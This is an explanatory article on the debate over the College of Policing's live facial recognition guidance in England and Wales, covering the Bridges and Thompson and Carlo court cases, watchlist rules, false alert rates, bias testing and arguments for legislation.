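# Criticism of the College of Policing's live facial recognition guidance

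## What the guidance is and why it was written

Live facial recognition (LFR) software compares faces passing a camera, in real time, with a list of people the police are looking for. On 22 March 2022 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, published national guidance on its use. The guidance is part of Authorised Professional Practice (APP), the College's official advice to forces. Rights groups and the government's own surveillance camera commissioner criticised what the guidance allowed, and many critics argued that only Parliament could authorise the technology. The dispute was still going on in November 2026, when ministers promised new laws and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

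### How LFR works

Officers first compile a watchlist, the set of images that the system will compare with passing faces. Software converts each image into a biometric template, a string of numbers describing the features of the face. A camera at the chosen site films people as they walk by. The software picks out each face, extracts a template from it and compares that template with those on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alert to a possible match. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* describes this process in six stages, closely following the Court of Appeal's description in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the case that prompted the guidance.

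Police can usually choose the threshold, although the manufacturer suggests a value. Lowering it produces more false alerts, in which the person is not the one on the watchlist, while raising it makes the system miss more of the people police want to find. The College of Policing's *Terminology* has a measure for each error. If ten people on the watchlist walk past and the system correctly flags nine, the true recognition rate is 90%. If the system wrongly flags one person in every 1,000 who pass, the false alert rate is 0.1%.

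The false alert rate counts everyone in the crowd, so it can be tiny even when a sizeable share of alerts are wrong. In December 2017 South Wales Police ran an LFR van for eight hours in Queen Street, a shopping street in Cardiff, with three watchlists totalling 919 entries. The Court of Appeal recorded that the system produced ten possible matches, two of which were wrong. The eight correct matches led to two arrests.

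After an alert, an operator compares the two images. If they seem to show different people, the police do nothing more. If they seem to match, officers nearby may approach the person, ask questions and, where the law allows, search or arrest them. The College expects officers to consider anything that could have made the software less accurate, such as poor light or a lowered head.

Nearly everyone an LFR camera scans is of no interest to the police. South Wales Police may have scanned around 500,000 faces over some 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018. When a face matched nobody, the system immediately deleted the image and the template, and no officer could see either. However, the force kept the ordinary camera footage for 31 days, as it did with other CCTV. It kept images that had set off an alert for up to 24 hours, and reports naming the people matched for 31 days.

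### The Bridges case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, was near the Queen Street van that day. In March 2018 he also attended a defence exhibition that tended to attract protests, where the force had cameras trained on the entrance. He was not on any watchlist. Backed by the campaign group Liberty, he sought judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. He lost in the Divisional Court in 2019, but on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed his appeal on three of its five grounds.

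The main ground concerned Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Any interference with that right must be "in accordance with the law", which means it must rest on published rules that have foreseeable effects and guard against arbitrary decisions. The judges found that South Wales Police had left too much to individual officers in deciding whom to list and where to use LFR, which they called the "who question" and the "where question". One of the force's documents let officers list "persons where intelligence is required", which the judges thought could cover anyone of interest to the police. On location, the force could offer little more than a statement that it had used LFR at all types of event, from concerts and sports fixtures to indoor arenas, which did not limit where it could use LFR in future.

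The force also lost on its data protection impact assessment, a document that sets out the risks of handling personal data. The force had assumed that LFR, used as the assessment described, would not infringe Article 8. The court held that it did, which made the assessment deficient.

The remaining failure concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies may affect different groups. South Wales Police had breached the duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The Court of Appeal noted that it had seen no clear evidence of such bias.

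Bridges failed to show that the two deployments were disproportionate. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible, and they refused to multiply it by the number of other people scanned. They accepted that a court might count the effect on everyone if a claimant challenged a general policy instead of particular deployments. The other ground he lost concerned a policy document required by the Data Protection Act 2018, and it failed because both deployments took place before that Act was in force.

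Campaigners and police have both relied on *Bridges*. The judges in that case accepted that the rules "need not be statutory" as long as they sit within a framework of law and there are effective means of enforcing them. A force's own published policies can count as "law" for this purpose, so the judges did not insist on a single national policy. They thought consistency between forces might be prudent and suggested that the Home Secretary could achieve it by amending the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, which Parliament approves.

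Bridges's lawyers had asked for tighter limits, under which police could use LFR only where they had reason to think a wanted person might be, and only at places such as airports or large public gatherings. They also wanted watchlists confined to serious criminals at large, with rules on where the images could come from. Neither court treated those limits as necessary, as Holgate and Farbey (2026) pointed out in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* when they upheld the Metropolitan Police's later policy. But the Court of Appeal was judging one force's open use of LFR during a trial. It expressly left aside national use and declined to consider what would happen if police connected the software to the country's CCTV network. *Bridges* therefore gives only limited support to anyone arguing for or against a national programme.

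### What legal force an APP has

The College expects everyone in policing to take its guidance into account, but does not oblige them to follow it. The College of Policing's *Using APP and guidelines* (2013, last updated in August 2024) describes APP and guidelines as the strongest guidance the College issues, but "not mandated". Officers should use professional discretion and may depart from an APP for a sound operational, ethical or situational reason if they can give a clear rationale. The force or the individual is then liable for the consequences. In another version of this advice, *Using APP*, the College similarly expects officers to "have regard to" APP but lets a force deviate for a legitimate operational reason.

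Departing from an APP still has consequences, because inspectors, complaints bodies, public inquiries and courts often use it as a standard. The College writes "must" where legislation applies and "should" where strong research evidence or expert agreement favours an approach. Most of the LFR rules use "should".

A statutory code of practice ranks above an APP. Section 39A of the Police Act 1996 empowers the College to issue such codes to chief officers with the Home Secretary's approval. Chief officers have a legal duty to have regard to these codes, including the *Code of Practice on Ethical Policing*. That duty is weaker than a duty to obey, but it is statutory, and chief officers have no such duty towards an APP. The College draws this distinction in *Why the Code of Ethics has changed*, where it explains that its 2024 Code of Ethics is not statutory and has the same status as its other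 guidance.

The Home Office tells the public in its *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* that forces "must follow" the guidance on LFR, a stronger claim than the College makes about it.

### From draft to publication

The College of Policing wrote a draft with the Home Office and policing experts, and held a public consultation on it from 17 May to 27 June 2021. Its notice inviting comments, *Police use of live facial recognition technology* (2021), reported that the Court of Appeal had found "a sufficient legislative framework" for police use of LFR, along with some issues to address. That was a generous reading, because although the judges had not asked for new legislation, they had found the legal framework as a whole, including the code and the force's own policies, insufficient.

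The College of Policing published the guidance in March 2022, about nine months after the consultation closed. The College said in its announcement, *Live facial recognition technology guidance published* (2022), that the guidance addressed the issues identified in *Bridges*.

### The main rules

Much of the guidance is instructions to chief officers on what to put in their own policies. This fits *Bridges*, which allowed local policies to supply the missing rules, but it also leaves each force to decide much for itself, including its target for false alerts.

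Under the guidance, police should use LFR only when less intrusive methods would not achieve the same purpose. Each deployment should be targeted, based on intelligence and limited in time and area. An officer of at least superintendent rank should authorise it in writing. In an emergency an inspector may do so, and a superintendent then decides whether the deployment continues. The authorising officer needs reasonable grounds to suspect that at least one person on the watchlist will be at the location at the relevant time. The Court of Appeal had given a nearly identical test as an example of what the South Wales documents lacked.

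The College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022) sets out rules on whom police may include on a watchlist. Every image must be necessary and proportionate, so police have to show that they need to find the person this way and that the aim justifies the intrusion. Officers should review the watchlist before each deployment and load it into the system no more than 24 hours beforehand. They may list people wanted by the courts, suspects, people whose presence would breach bail or a court order, missing people at increased risk and people who present a risk of harm. More controversially, they may also list some victims, potential witnesses and close associates. Forces should record whether a watchlist includes anyone under 18 or under 13. The software has more difficulty recognising young children and telling them apart.

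Under the College of Policing's *Where* (2022), forces should put up signs that people can see in time to avoid the cameras. Bridges said he had no such warning in Queen Street. Forces should also announce deployments beforehand on their websites and social media, unless a critical threat leaves no time. They should give extra thought to privacy at sites such as hospitals, schools and places of worship, though the College does not rule any of them out.

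Chief officers should also involve their police and crime commissioner, the elected official who holds the force to account. The commissioner's role is oversight, particularly of procurement, public engagement and performance. These rules do not give commissioners the power to approve or stop a deployment.

The College also responded to the court's other concerns. Under the guidance, forces should carry out data protection and equality assessments and test suppliers' claims about their software's accuracy across demographic groups. Each force should also commit in its policy to deleting unmatched templates automatically. The Court of Appeal, however, had considered deletion crucial and hoped to see it made a clear requirement of any adequate legal framework.

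These rules apply only when police use LFR openly to find people on a watchlist. They do not cover covert use, searches of recorded images, searches from an officer's phone, tracking someone from camera to camera, or systems that private companies run.

### The current version

The guidance has hardly changed since 2022. In July 2026 the watchlist page still carried only its original date. The College marked the page on locations as updated on 27 July 2023, but the edit listed in its *Latest changes to APP* merely replaced "Her Majesty" with "His Majesty". In June 2025 the College issued separate guidance on data ethics, data-driven technologies and artificial intelligence, announced in its *New technology guidance and APPs published* (2025), but left the LFR rules unchanged. Meanwhile the technology spread from "a small number" of forces in 2021, according to the College, to thirteen by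 November 2025, according to the Home Office.

Some critics want live facial recognition (LFR) banned. Privacy International's *Consultation on Live facial recognition Authorised Professional Practice Feedback form* (2021), a joint response to the draft guidance by rights groups, takes this position. Others want Parliament to legislate before police use LFR. Sampson, then the commissioner, welcomed the guidance in *The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's response to the College of Policing* but saw the larger question as one for Parliament. Police forces have relied on existing law supplemented by guidance. The Norfolk and Suffolk Constabularies' *LFR Legal Mandate* sets out this approach, acknowledging that LFR has no dedicated Act and listing several other sources of law that regulate it.

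## Objections to what the guidance allows

### The case for a ban

In June 2021, the rights groups Privacy International, Liberty, Defend Digital Me, Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch responded jointly to the College of Policing's *Consultation on Live facial recognition Authorised Professional Practice* (2021). They answered the College's questions about its draft, but did not think better drafting could make LFR acceptable. They wanted it banned from public spaces even if Parliament passed a law to regulate it.

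To find one wanted person, police have to take a biometric reading of everyone who walks past. Rules about watchlists, signs and deletion limit what police do before and after that reading but cannot remove it. The groups saw choosing when and to whom to reveal one's identity as central to dignity and autonomy. If police can identify anyone in a street, people may become more careful about where they go and what they say, even if no officer approaches them. The groups also feared that live facial recognition would add to existing discrimination. They cited reports that the Metropolitan Police used stop and search disproportionately on Black people, and Amnesty International's criticism of the force's Gangs Matrix, a database of suspected gang members, as racially discriminatory.

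The police respond that a scan has almost no effect on an innocent passer-by. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, argued in Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* that people who are not wanted can go "peacefully on their way" while the system immediately deletes their data. The Court of Appeal similarly called the effect on one man negligible in *Bridges*.

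Neither point fully answers the groups' argument about what happens to a society when police can use LFR routinely. The High Court did not consider that question in 2026 either. Holgate and Farbey recorded that the claimants did not challenge the Met's policy as disproportionate or argue that LFR is always unlawful. One claimant, Big Brother Watch director Silkie Carlo, had signed the 2021 response.

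In August 2026, all of the groups except Privacy International joined other organisations in asking Nottinghamshire Police to halt its planned roll-out, according to *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live Face Recognition* (Collings, 2026).

### Who may be on a watchlist

Many of the groups' detailed objections could also persuade someone who would accept LFR under tighter rules. The groups thought it hard to justify putting victims and witnesses on watchlists. They complained that the draft did not limit watchlists to photos police had obtained lawfully, and that it allowed images from social media and third parties. They also thought the draft left room for intelligence gathering, a purpose the Court of Appeal had found too open-ended.

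The College had promised to publish a summary of the changes it made after the consultation. Its March 2022 announcement listed the main safeguards but not the changes since the draft.

The final rules partly address the objection about images. The College of Policing now tells forces to use only images that police lawfully hold, and to prefer pictures the police took themselves. But with the authorising officer's approval, forces may also use lawfully held images that came from public bodies, foreign law enforcement agencies, private companies or individuals. The rules do not mention images from social media, and do not clearly exclude them.

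The final guidance has no intelligence-gathering category as open as "persons where intelligence is required", which the Court of Appeal criticised, but police may still put a potential witness on a watchlist because of what that person may know. They may also list anyone who presents a "risk of harm", which can include financial harm or a possible threat to national security. The officer must explain why police need to find that person to manage the risk.

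The journalist Flora Thompson (2022) reported the groups' reactions on publication day in *Police guidance on facial recognition technology 'a hammer blow to privacy'*. Carlo called the guidance "an atrocious policy" that specifically allowed police to list innocent people, including victims, potential witnesses and people with mental health problems. Emmanuelle Andrews of Liberty again called for a ban, saying that new guidance did not solve the underlying problem because LFR still collected biometric data from everyone. David Tucker, the College's head of crime, replied that police would use LFR only where less intrusive methods would not work, and that it would help them catch stalkers, terrorists and other dangerous offenders. He was defending the listing of suspects and did not address Carlo's objection to listing innocent people.

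Fraser Sampson, then the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, raised five concerns about the guidance in April 2022, the first about using facial recognition to find witnesses. He argued that a witness is usually someone who has already agreed to help, so police do not need a camera to identify them. He said that searching for people because a surveillance system placed them near a crime would treat everyone "like walk-on extras on a police film set". He accepted that a terrorist attack or natural disaster might justify searching recorded footage afterwards, but wanted this exception drafted carefully so that it did not become a catch-all.

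The College tried to limit the listing of victims, witnesses and associates by telling police to include them on watchlists only "by exception", with a written rationale. It also noted that Sampson's predecessor had accepted in November 2020 that police might need live facial recognition to find such people. The guidance's three examples all involve serious danger or violence, but its rules do not restrict the listing of these people to cases of serious crime.

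Rob Watts, chief executive of the facial recognition company Corsight AI, responded to Sampson by praising the College's "clear and comprehensive guidance on a challenging issue" (Jacques, 2022, *'Clear and comprehensive' guidance on LFR should be commended despite concerns*). As a vendor, Corsight has a commercial interest in police using the technology.

### Could police list a witness to a stabbing?

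One of the College's illustrations is very similar to a case in which the only footage of a stabbing shows the faces of bystanders but not of the attackers, who are still at large.

An officer would need reasonable grounds to suspect that a bystander had important information. A bystander who had a clear view of the attack could meet this test. The watchlist image would be a still from the footage, so police would not need to know the person's name. If the camera belonged to a shop, the authorising officer would have to approve the use of the image. The officer applying would explain in writing why police needed to find the bystander and why less intrusive methods would not be enough. The authorising officer would weigh this against the bystander's privacy, including the possibility that the person had chosen not to come forward. The force should also make sure that officers at the scene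 know who on the list is a witness, so that they respond appropriately to an alert.

A force following the College's guidance could therefore list the bystander. Under its September 2024 policy, which Holgate and Farbey quoted, the Met could list the bystander only if they also fell into another category, such as vulnerable people in need of protection. It could list the stabbing victim, but only with specific intelligence that the victim was likely to be in the area.

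| Person sought | College guidance | Met policy |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects | Suspects in any offence | At a crime hotspot, suspects in serious crime or in the main types of offence there |
| Victims | Victims of any offence, by exception | Victims of serious crime, with specific intelligence on where they will be |
| Potential witnesses | By exception | No category |
| Close associates of wanted people | By exception | No category |
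| Missing people | Those at medium risk of harm or above | At a missing person hotspot, everyone missing whom the force is seeking |
| People with past terrorism convictions | No separate category | Yes, when protecting an event or critical infrastructure |

The Met's list is narrower than the College's on witnesses and associates, but wider on missing people and past terrorism offences. The Met scans millions of faces a year without a witness category, which weakens the case that police need one. The High Court's ruling does not show that the College's version is lawful, because the judges considered only the Met's policy.

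### Sensitive places, children and covered faces

The groups said police should never use LFR outside hospitals, schools or places of worship. The College of Policing asks only for extra care at these sites and at polling stations, care homes, legal advice centres and demonstrations. It leaves the decision to the authorising officer, who should consider whether police could achieve the same aim elsewhere and, where practicable, consult someone responsible for the site. The Met's policy takes the same approach. A complete ban would stop police using LFR outside a school to find someone they believed was about to attack it. But without a ban, parents and worshippers have to rely on an officer's judgement of what is proportionate.

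On children, the groups called the draft's dividing line at age 13 arbitrary and asked for a child rights impact assessment. The College kept the line because the software has difficulty with younger children. Under the guidance, officers should take legal and technical advice before asking to add a child under 13 to a watchlist. The College requires equality, community and data protection assessments, but not a separate one on children's rights.

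The groups also said that police had stopped people during trials for covering their faces, and wanted the College to forbid such stops. The draft included a reminder that officers normally have no power to make people remove clothing just because they are passing an LFR camera. The College kept the reminder but did not add the ban. It largely addressed another of the groups' complaints, that forces did not have to publish their policies. Forces should now publish them unless doing so would compromise police tactics, and should also publish a register of deployments.

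### Terminology, terrorism and the chilling effect

Sampson also found the guidance unclear about how an LFR search differs from mass screening or a forensic database search, and about what training and accreditation each requires. The College does distinguish LFR from searches where an officer submits a chosen face, and it expects forces to train their staff, but neither point settles what accreditation standards should apply.

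On counter-terrorism, Sampson cited the case of Jean Charles de Menezes, whom police shot dead in London after a surveillance officer misidentified him. He asked what safeguards would apply if police relied on LFR in such circumstances, and whether a judge should approve deployments, as with some other kinds of surveillance. The College left approval with a senior police officer. Its main safeguard against a mistaken match is that a trained person reviews each alert, but de Menezes died because of a human error. The Met has since added a more specific rule that officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for an arrest or search.

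Sampson also complained that the College concentrated on data rights and neglected the chilling effect, in which people avoid travelling, meeting or speaking openly because police may be watching. This was not entirely fair, since the guidance tells chief officers to consider freedom of religion, expression and assembly, and calls for very careful thought before using LFR at a demonstration. But officers assess one deployment at a time, and a series of deployments that each seem justified could together make people feel watched wherever they go. The College does not make anyone responsible for assessing that combined effect.

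### How often the software is wrong

The groups accused the College of playing down how often police stopped the wrong person. They took a picture in the draft to mean that one stop in ten would be a mistake. They said the true figure in the Met's early trials was two in three, citing a 2019 report by Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray for the University of Essex. The picture may have been about something else, because in the final guidance's nine-out-of-ten example, the tenth is a person the system missed, not a false alert.

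The two sides also calculated error rates differently. The groups divided mistaken stops by all stops, while the College of Policing's false alert rate divides mistaken alerts by everyone whose face is scanned. Under the College's *Key performance metrics* (2022), that rate should usually be 0.1% or less. Suppose the software scans 100,000 people, ten of whom are on the watchlist, and finds nine of the ten. At a rate of 0.1%, it would also flag about 100 people by mistake. The force would meet the College's target even though about 92% of its roughly 109 alerts were wrong.

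Recent false alert rates differ widely depending on whether they are measured against faces scanned or against alerts. The Met reported a rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. British Transport Police had almost exactly the same rate in a pilot at London stations, with one false alert from over 330,000 faces. But that was the pilot's only alert, as Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) pointed out, so all of its alerts were wrong. The Met's rate was 0.56% in 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020, according to figures in the South West Londoner that only make sense as shares of alerts.

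The Met's accuracy has improved since the trials the groups cited. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the force's software on footage from real deployments. At a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly flagged one person in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000, and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. A longer list gives each passer-by more chances to resemble someone on it. The College says watchlist size matters less than crowd size, but in this test a list ten times as long produced ten times as many false alerts.

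Holgate and Farbey also set out results from London's streets. From January to 10 September 2024 the Met had one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of its alerts were false. Over the rest of that year none of its 453 alerts was false. Between January and 10 October 2025 it had 12 false alerts, four of which led to no contact with the person. The Met had raised its threshold to 0.64 in July 2024, which may explain part of the improvement. These figures do not show how many wanted people the system missed.

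In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, its Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, cited the 12 false alerts as evidence that LFR is highly accurate. The figures support him on false alerts. They also make the College's 0.1% false alert rate look far too lenient, since three million faces would produce 3,000 false alerts at that rate.

A rare mistake can still be serious for the person involved. In February 2024 the Met's system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. The Met later agreed to pay him a settlement.

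### Whether errors fall more heavily on Black people

The groups thought the draft acknowledged the risk of racial bias without showing forces how to deal with it. Suppliers treat their training data as commercially sensitive, and the groups wanted the College to discourage forces from buying software they could not examine. They also doubted that police could audit their own systems independently. The College accepted that forces might never learn what data a supplier had used. It expected them to test the supplier's claims, but did not require an independent tester.

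Police can test a system without seeing its training data by using a "blue watchlist". They put volunteers on a list, send them past the camera and count how many the system recognises. The College suggests using police officers and staff as volunteers. Sampson objected that ethnic minorities are under-represented in policing, so the results could be least reliable for the people most at risk of bias. If only five of 100 volunteers were Black, a single missed face would cut the recognition rate for Black people from 100% to 80%. Forces could avoid this by recruiting volunteers from outside the police, which the College's wording allows.

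Chiswick told the High Court that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender. The claimants did not dispute this, but they were not bringing an equality claim, and the judges were not referred to the text of the NPL's report. The Met's figures for 2025 showed that eight of its ten false alerts involved Black people. The force told the BBC that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

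Whether the Met is right depends partly on who walked past its cameras. Chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided about one time in 18 if half of those people were Black, but only about one time in 2,400 if a quarter were. The true proportion is unknown because the system deletes unmatched faces almost immediately. The Court of Appeal had recognised in *Bridges* that deleting faces to protect privacy makes bias harder to measure.

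Even a significant imbalance would not prove that the software was at fault. A false alert requires someone on the watchlist who resembles the passer-by, so a watchlist with many Black people will tend to produce more false alerts for Black passers-by, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The groups had seen this problem in 2021, when they complained that the draft did not apply the equality duty to the choice of watchlist images or of the communities where police use LFR. In the final guidance the College applies the duty to every aspect of a deployment. The Home Office went further on testing in November 2026, saying that any such technology police use must undergo rigorous and independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.

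## Whether guidance can do the work of an Act of Parliament

The College could answer many of its critics by rewriting the guidance, for instance to take witnesses off watchlists or set a lower target for false alerts. A rewrite would not satisfy those who think Parliament should make the rules on scanning whole crowds.

Critics who want an Act often argue that police have no proper legal basis for using LFR without one. They often also make a political argument that, even if police are acting lawfully, elected representatives should decide whether they may use LFR and on what terms. English courts have so far rejected the legal argument. That does not settle the political one, because judges decide whether a public body has kept within its powers, not whether Parliament should have set different ones.

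### What the law requires

Police get their power to use LFR from the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. In 2019, at the first stage of the *Bridges* case, the Divisional Court held that officers' common law duty to prevent and detect crime allows them to use, keep and disclose people's images. Police use CCTV, body-worn video and number-plate cameras on the same basis.

The common law does not authorise what judges call "intrusive methods". Police need statutory powers to take fingerprints or a DNA swab, or to get a warrant to enter property. The Divisional Court decided that LFR was not intrusive in this physical sense. A critic could object that this test covers how police obtain the data but not what they can do with it, since a facial template can identify someone much as a fingerprint does. The Court of Appeal partly recognised this when it ranked LFR as more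 intrusive than ordinary photography but less intrusive than keeping fingerprints and DNA. But it used the ranking to decide how precise the rules had to be, and did not consider whether police needed an Act.

Bridges did not dispute the common law power on appeal, and the claimants in the 2026 case accepted it too. The power's application to LFR therefore rests on one first-instance ruling that no higher court has had to review.

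Police also have to show that their use of the power is "in accordance with the law", which an Act does not guarantee. Holgate and Farbey discussed two stop and search cases that illustrate this. The Terrorism Act 2000 let officers stop people on a hunch, without suspecting them of anything, and in *Gillan v United Kingdom* (2010) the European Court of Human Rights held that this power failed the test. In *Roberts* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld a different power, which police could use only on evidence-based grounds, in a defined area and for a limited time. Both powers were statutory, and the outcome depended on how tightly the rules limited officers' discretion.

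### The Ryder Review

Ryder (2022), *The Ryder Review*, made a detailed case for legislation in June 2022, three months after the College published its guidance. In 2019 a House of Commons committee had called for an independent review of how public bodies use and keep biometric data. The government had not responded six months later, so the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, commissioned one, led by the barrister Matthew Ryder. His team studied existing research and interviewed 24 people, including officials from the Met, the College of Policing, Liberty and Big Brother Watch.

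Nearly all of them said that the law was not fit for purpose. Ryder described it as a patchwork of human rights, data protection, discrimination and criminal justice rules, with no single framework for biometrics. The Human Rights Act generally does not bind private companies. Data protection law gives biometric data special protection only when someone processes it to identify a person, so that protection may not cover software that sorts faces by race or sex. Oversight was so fragmented that police forces did not know whom to ask for advice.

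The College could not have closed the first of these gaps, because it has no authority over private companies. But the interviews ended in February 2021, about three months before the College published its draft, so the interviewees did not take the guidance into account when they judged the law.

The main one of Ryder's ten recommendations was a new Act, covering all biometric technologies, that would set out what public and private bodies must do before using them on the public. The Act would be supplemented by a legally binding code of practice for LFR. Ryder recommended that everyone stop using LFR in public until both existed. He also proposed a national ethics board with a statutory role in advising public bodies. A public body that went ahead against the board's advice would have to publish its reasons within 14 days and before deployment. A force that departs from the College's guidance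 needs a clear rationale but does not have to put it to an outside board.

In the review, Ryder also used the history of DNA retention to show how long a mistake in biometric law can last. In 1998 police unlawfully kept a sample from a man acquitted of burglary, and later used it to identify him as a rapist. Partly in response, Parliament changed the law in 2001 to let police keep DNA and fingerprints almost indefinitely. Within a few years the UK had the world's largest DNA database, on which young Black men were over-represented. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the system in 2008, and Parliament tightened the rules in 2012. This history also weakens the assumption that an Act would restrain the police, because the 2001 mistake was itself legislation.

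His argument about consent is harder to answer. He wrote that authorities too often treated an election victory or a loose reading of public opinion as a mandate for intrusive data collection. After the Met won in the High Court in 2026, its Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said that around 80% of Londoners supported LFR, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. That level of support is relevant to whether police should use LFR at all, but it does not show whether Londoners would put a stabbing witness on a watchlist or how long a list they would accept.

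### The costs of waiting

The strongest objection to Ryder's plan concerns the suspension. The Met says LFR has helped it arrest more than 2,100 people since the start of 2024, including more than 100 sex offenders. Officers might have caught some of them anyway. But if police had stopped using LFR in June 2022 until Parliament passed an Act, they would still be waiting more than four years later. This objection doesn't apply to legislation itself, since Parliament could pass an Act while police continued to use LFR.

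Guidance is also more flexible than an Act. The College can revise it without waiting for parliamentary time, although it has hardly done so. The courts have accepted that the law need not answer every question in advance, and that over-rigid rules can themselves lead to unjustified interference with people's rights.

Ryder argued that strict law does not hold back useful technology, and that clear rules free those who want to act responsibly from having to regulate themselves. Police forces had some reason to agree after *Bridges*, in which South Wales Police learned only after some 50 deployments that its own rules were inadequate.

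### How the Met's policy came before the court

The 2026 case *Thompson and Carlo* tested whether a force could meet the legal standard with its own policy. Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped after a false alert in February 2024, brought the claim with Silkie Carlo. She said she had stayed away from a protest at the King's Coronation because the Met had announced it would use LFR there.

The claimants began their claim in May 2024, challenging the policy then in force. The Met asked them to pause the claim during a "thorough and detailed" review. It accepted that some of the policy was unclear and could make its approach seem more permissive than it intended. The Met published a new policy on 11 September 2024, and the claimants changed their case to challenge that one.

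Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* presents the review as an achievement of the legal action. The legal claim may have influenced the result, but the Met had decided on 14 March to hold a review, ten weeks before the claimants went to court.

Big Brother Watch also says that the old policy had broad categories for people at "risk of harm", victims and associates of people on the watchlist. The College's guidance has similar categories. The court never ruled on the old policy's categories, because the claimants withdrew their challenge to it as part of a settlement.

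### What counts as arbitrary

The dispute was over whether the Met's policy left officers so much discretion that their decisions could be arbitrary. Everyone agreed that the Met had published the policy and that people could understand it. The judges used Lord Bingham's definition of arbitrary decisions as ones based on "whim, caprice, malice, predilection" or an improper purpose. Even a very broad power can pass this test, provided clear principles govern its use.

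This standard was difficult for the claimants to meet. They argued that the Met could use LFR in too many places, but a force can follow a clear rule and still scan far more people than it needs to. That objection would concern the policy's proportionality, which they had chosen not to challenge. They also did not name any safeguard that the policy lacked, which the judges called "telling".

### The "why", "who" and "where" limits

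The Met may use LFR for three purposes: to police hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, and to find someone at a location based on specific intelligence that they are there. The argument in court was mainly about crime hotspots.

A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where crime, or the rate at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for that part of London. To find hotspots, the Met divides the city into hexagons and scores each on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened, also taking neighbouring hexagons into account. Because the Met compares each area only with others in the same local command, even the safest parts of London will have hotspots.

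Officers may also use "operational experience" to identify a hotspot, which the claimants thought was too subjective. The judges disagreed. They read the phrase as meaning the force's collective knowledge of London, applied to the specific question of whether an area falls in the top quarter.

Police can put five groups of people on a crime hotspot watchlist. Two are linked to the location: people suspected of the main types of offence committed there, and people under court orders connected with those offences. The Met's barrister accepted that the other three have no such link. They are people suspected of serious crime anywhere, people wanted by the courts, and offenders under special public protection arrangements.

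The claimants said this meant police could look for someone from south-west London in the north-east of the city. Holgate and Farbey replied that once police are using a watchlist that could locate some people, adding more names causes no further intrusion on innocent passers-by. A longer list doesn't make the scan itself more intrusive, since the camera reads every face anyway, but it did raise the risk of a false match in the National Physical Laboratory's test.

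The policy limits cameras to the hotspot or access routes within about 300 metres of it. An officer must then decide whether the deployment is proportionate, considering whether a less intrusive method would work and whether LFR might deter people from protesting. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes this assessment as "a real and effective safeguard". The judges relied on the combination of limits and contrasted it with the lack of criteria in *Bridges*.

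### How much of London is open to LFR

The claimants tried to show with figures that the hotspot rule barely limited the police. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, estimated that 47% of the Met's area could count as a crime hotspot and that access routes added another 38%, for a total of 85%. Chiswick, giving evidence for the Met, objected that Utley had included private homes, back gardens and the River Thames. Utley had also counted everywhere within 300 metres of a hotspot, when the policy allows only actual access routes.

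The Met's own analysts estimated that hotspots cover 25% of London, and that the parts of them where police could physically use LFR cover 7.6%. Utley then repeated his analysis using only roads, paths and roadsides, and got 52% for hotspots and 10% for access routes, or 62% in all.

| Estimate | Crime hotspots | Access routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utley, all land | 47% | 38% | 85% |
| Utley, roads and paths only | 52% | 10% | 62% |
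| Met, all land | 25% | Not included | 25% |
| Met, usable public space as a share of all land | 7.6% | Not included | 7.6% |

The 62% and 7.6% figures are not directly comparable. The Met excluded houses and rivers from the area it counted as usable, but apparently still divided by the whole area of London, including houses and rivers. For someone worried about meeting a camera, the relevant figure is the share of streets open to LFR. If public space is spread fairly evenly, that share is about a quarter on the Met's figures, before counting access routes.

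Much of the remaining gap may come from the definition of a hotspot. An area qualifies if either its crime rate or the increase in that rate is in the top quarter. Hotspots could therefore make up anywhere from 25% of areas, if the same areas meet both criteria, to 50%, if no area meets both. The Met's estimate is at the bottom of that range and Utley's first estimate is near the top. The written policy may therefore allow LFR in more places than the Met currently treats as hotspots.

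The judges found none of this useful and refused to admit Utley's reports. They said the size of the area a policy covers does not show whether decisions are arbitrary, so a policy could be lawful even if it covered most of London, or unlawful even if it covered very little. The claimants had not challenged the choice of the top quarter, and Utley had not studied whether hotspots were just the busiest places. Chiswick gave evidence that they were not. Tower Bridge and Tate Modern did not qualify, while Thornton Heath did, with about nine faces a minute passing the camera. The judges' reasoning on the legal question is sound. But supporters of legislation want Parliament to make choices such as the share of London's streets where people may have their faces scanned.

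### The equality watchdog's intervention

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that enforces equality law in Britain, intervened in support of the claimants. It does not oppose LFR, and told the court that responsible use could help prevent crime. But it wanted clear rules to ensure that police used the technology only when necessary, and a stronger justification for using it at protests.

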